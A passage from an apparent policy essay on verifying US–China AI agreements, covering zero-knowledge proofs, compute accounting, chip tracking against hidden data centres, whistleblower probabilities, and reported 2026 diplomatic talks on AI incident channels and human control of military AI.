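An inspector would also lose many of the ordinary certificate's advantages. It could no longer run a private checker that the host has never seen, because both sides must agree on the circuit beforehand. If someone later found a bug in the circuit, the inspector could not re-check old proofs, because it would hold only short files that the faulty circuit had approved. It would have to ask the host to make new ones.

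Checking the full proof in a neutral building keeps the private checker and avoids the circuit, but the building must be guarded. This seems the better choice for two governments that can agree on a site. The host could keep the proof there in a safe with two locks, in case the checker turned out to be unsound.

Zero-knowledge proofs can avoid the hardware problem if the device that receives a command checks a proof before acting on it. If the switch on the border link moved only for commands with a valid proof from the certified controller, it wouldn't matter what else the host ran in its data centre. The inspector would have to trust only the switch, and half of the link is on the inspector's own territory.

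### Counting chip-hours, and the second cluster

Suppose the host has a million AI chips and has declared 990,000 of them, in 20 data centres. Every program there has a valid certificate. The other 10,000 chips are in a converted factory.

| Evidence | From the 20 declared sites | From the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | All valid | None |
| Signed reports from the chips | All match the certificates | None, because the host fitted no devices |
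| Recomputed samples | All match | None, because nobody tapped its fibres |
| Chip count | 990,000 | 10,000 missing from the total |

Only the last row reveals the host's factory, and only if the inspector knows the total to within 1%. The first three rows would be the same if the factory didn't exist. Better proofs about the declared sites wouldn't help.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ten thousand chips can pass that threshold within 100 days. If each does 400 trillion useful operations a second, which is realistic for a recent chip, together they do about 3.5 × 10^25 in that time.

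The inspector also has to account for computing time at the declared sites. At that speed, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 24 million chip-hours in 100 days. If the inspector can confirm that 20 million of them went on permitted work, the remaining 4 million are too few for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. But two such data centres have 8 million unexplained hours between them and could share one run if training across sites works well, so the inspector has to add up the unexplained hours for the whole country. Power meters can help by showing roughly how heavily the chips are being used, though Baker and colleagues include them among the methods that still have unsolved technical problems.

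To deal with hidden sites, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of looking for buildings, because they expect secret data centres to be hard to find and very few factories make advanced chips. The inspector would count the chips at the factory, then use inspections and cameras to check that they stayed in declared places. That could work well for new chips. For chips already sold, the inspector would depend on old sales records and the host's own declaration, and a 1% error in a count of a million would leave 10,000 chips that could be at a hidden site.

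The factory would draw about 14 megawatts if each chip used 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. Many ordinary industrial sites use as much, so the factory could easily go unnoticed in satellite images and power records. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. Harack and colleagues think such outside observation can reveal broadly what a state is building, such as its investment in power and computing, but not the details of its computations.

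Three of the six methods that Baker and colleagues describe rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage. They consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to work. Both views could be right, depending on how many people know about the factory. To use invented numbers, if 200 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people it is 18%, and a host that picks them for their loyalty can lower it further.

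Baker and colleagues hope that six largely independent methods will make up for one another's failures. They might at the declared sites, but at the factory the three methods that depend on devices would all fail for the same reason, unless somebody had counted the chips. Adding more device-based methods would hardly help, just as adding another proof checker hardly helps if it has the same bug.

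### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

On 20 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks did not cover export controls on chips. Days later, after a summit at the White House, both sides announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Washington calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue, according to the texts in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

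Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Sharing a method is easier than sharing a result, because neither side has to believe the other's claims about its models.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. On 20 November Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

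TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They also haven't defined a "major" operation or said how much a person must do to count as involved. Engineers could prove that a launch program waits for an officer's signed approval, but not that the officer thought about the decision or that the army had no other launch program. The one rule the two presidents are said to agree on concerns weapons, where Harack and colleagues expect verification to remain limited even after years of work.

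Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect little more than incident reports for now. The consultant Paul Triolo says both countries would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries' relationship allows.

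Chips are becoming harder to count from abroad. The United States tightened its chip restrictions again on 16 November, including those on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres. Bessent says that China is ordering few of the American chips it is still allowed to buy, because it is trying to build its own (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If China makes more of its own chips, American sales records would cover a smaller share of its supply, and an inspector would need access to Chinese factories. China would presumably ask for the same access to American suppliers.

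Researchers have gone further than the governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, argues that verification could help both countries pursue shared safety commitments with more confidence that the other is complying. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) concludes that rivals may be able to study verification together without the risks that joint AI work often brings, such as revealing secrets or making a rival's models more capable.

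One precedent cited for sharing proof checkers dates from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of its locks against unauthorised nuclear detonation. It could do this because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. A proof checker of a few hundred lines would be even easier to share, and the two governments could test each other's checkers without first agreeing on any limits to AI. Joint work on chip counting would be harder to start, since it would require each side to reveal how many chips it has.
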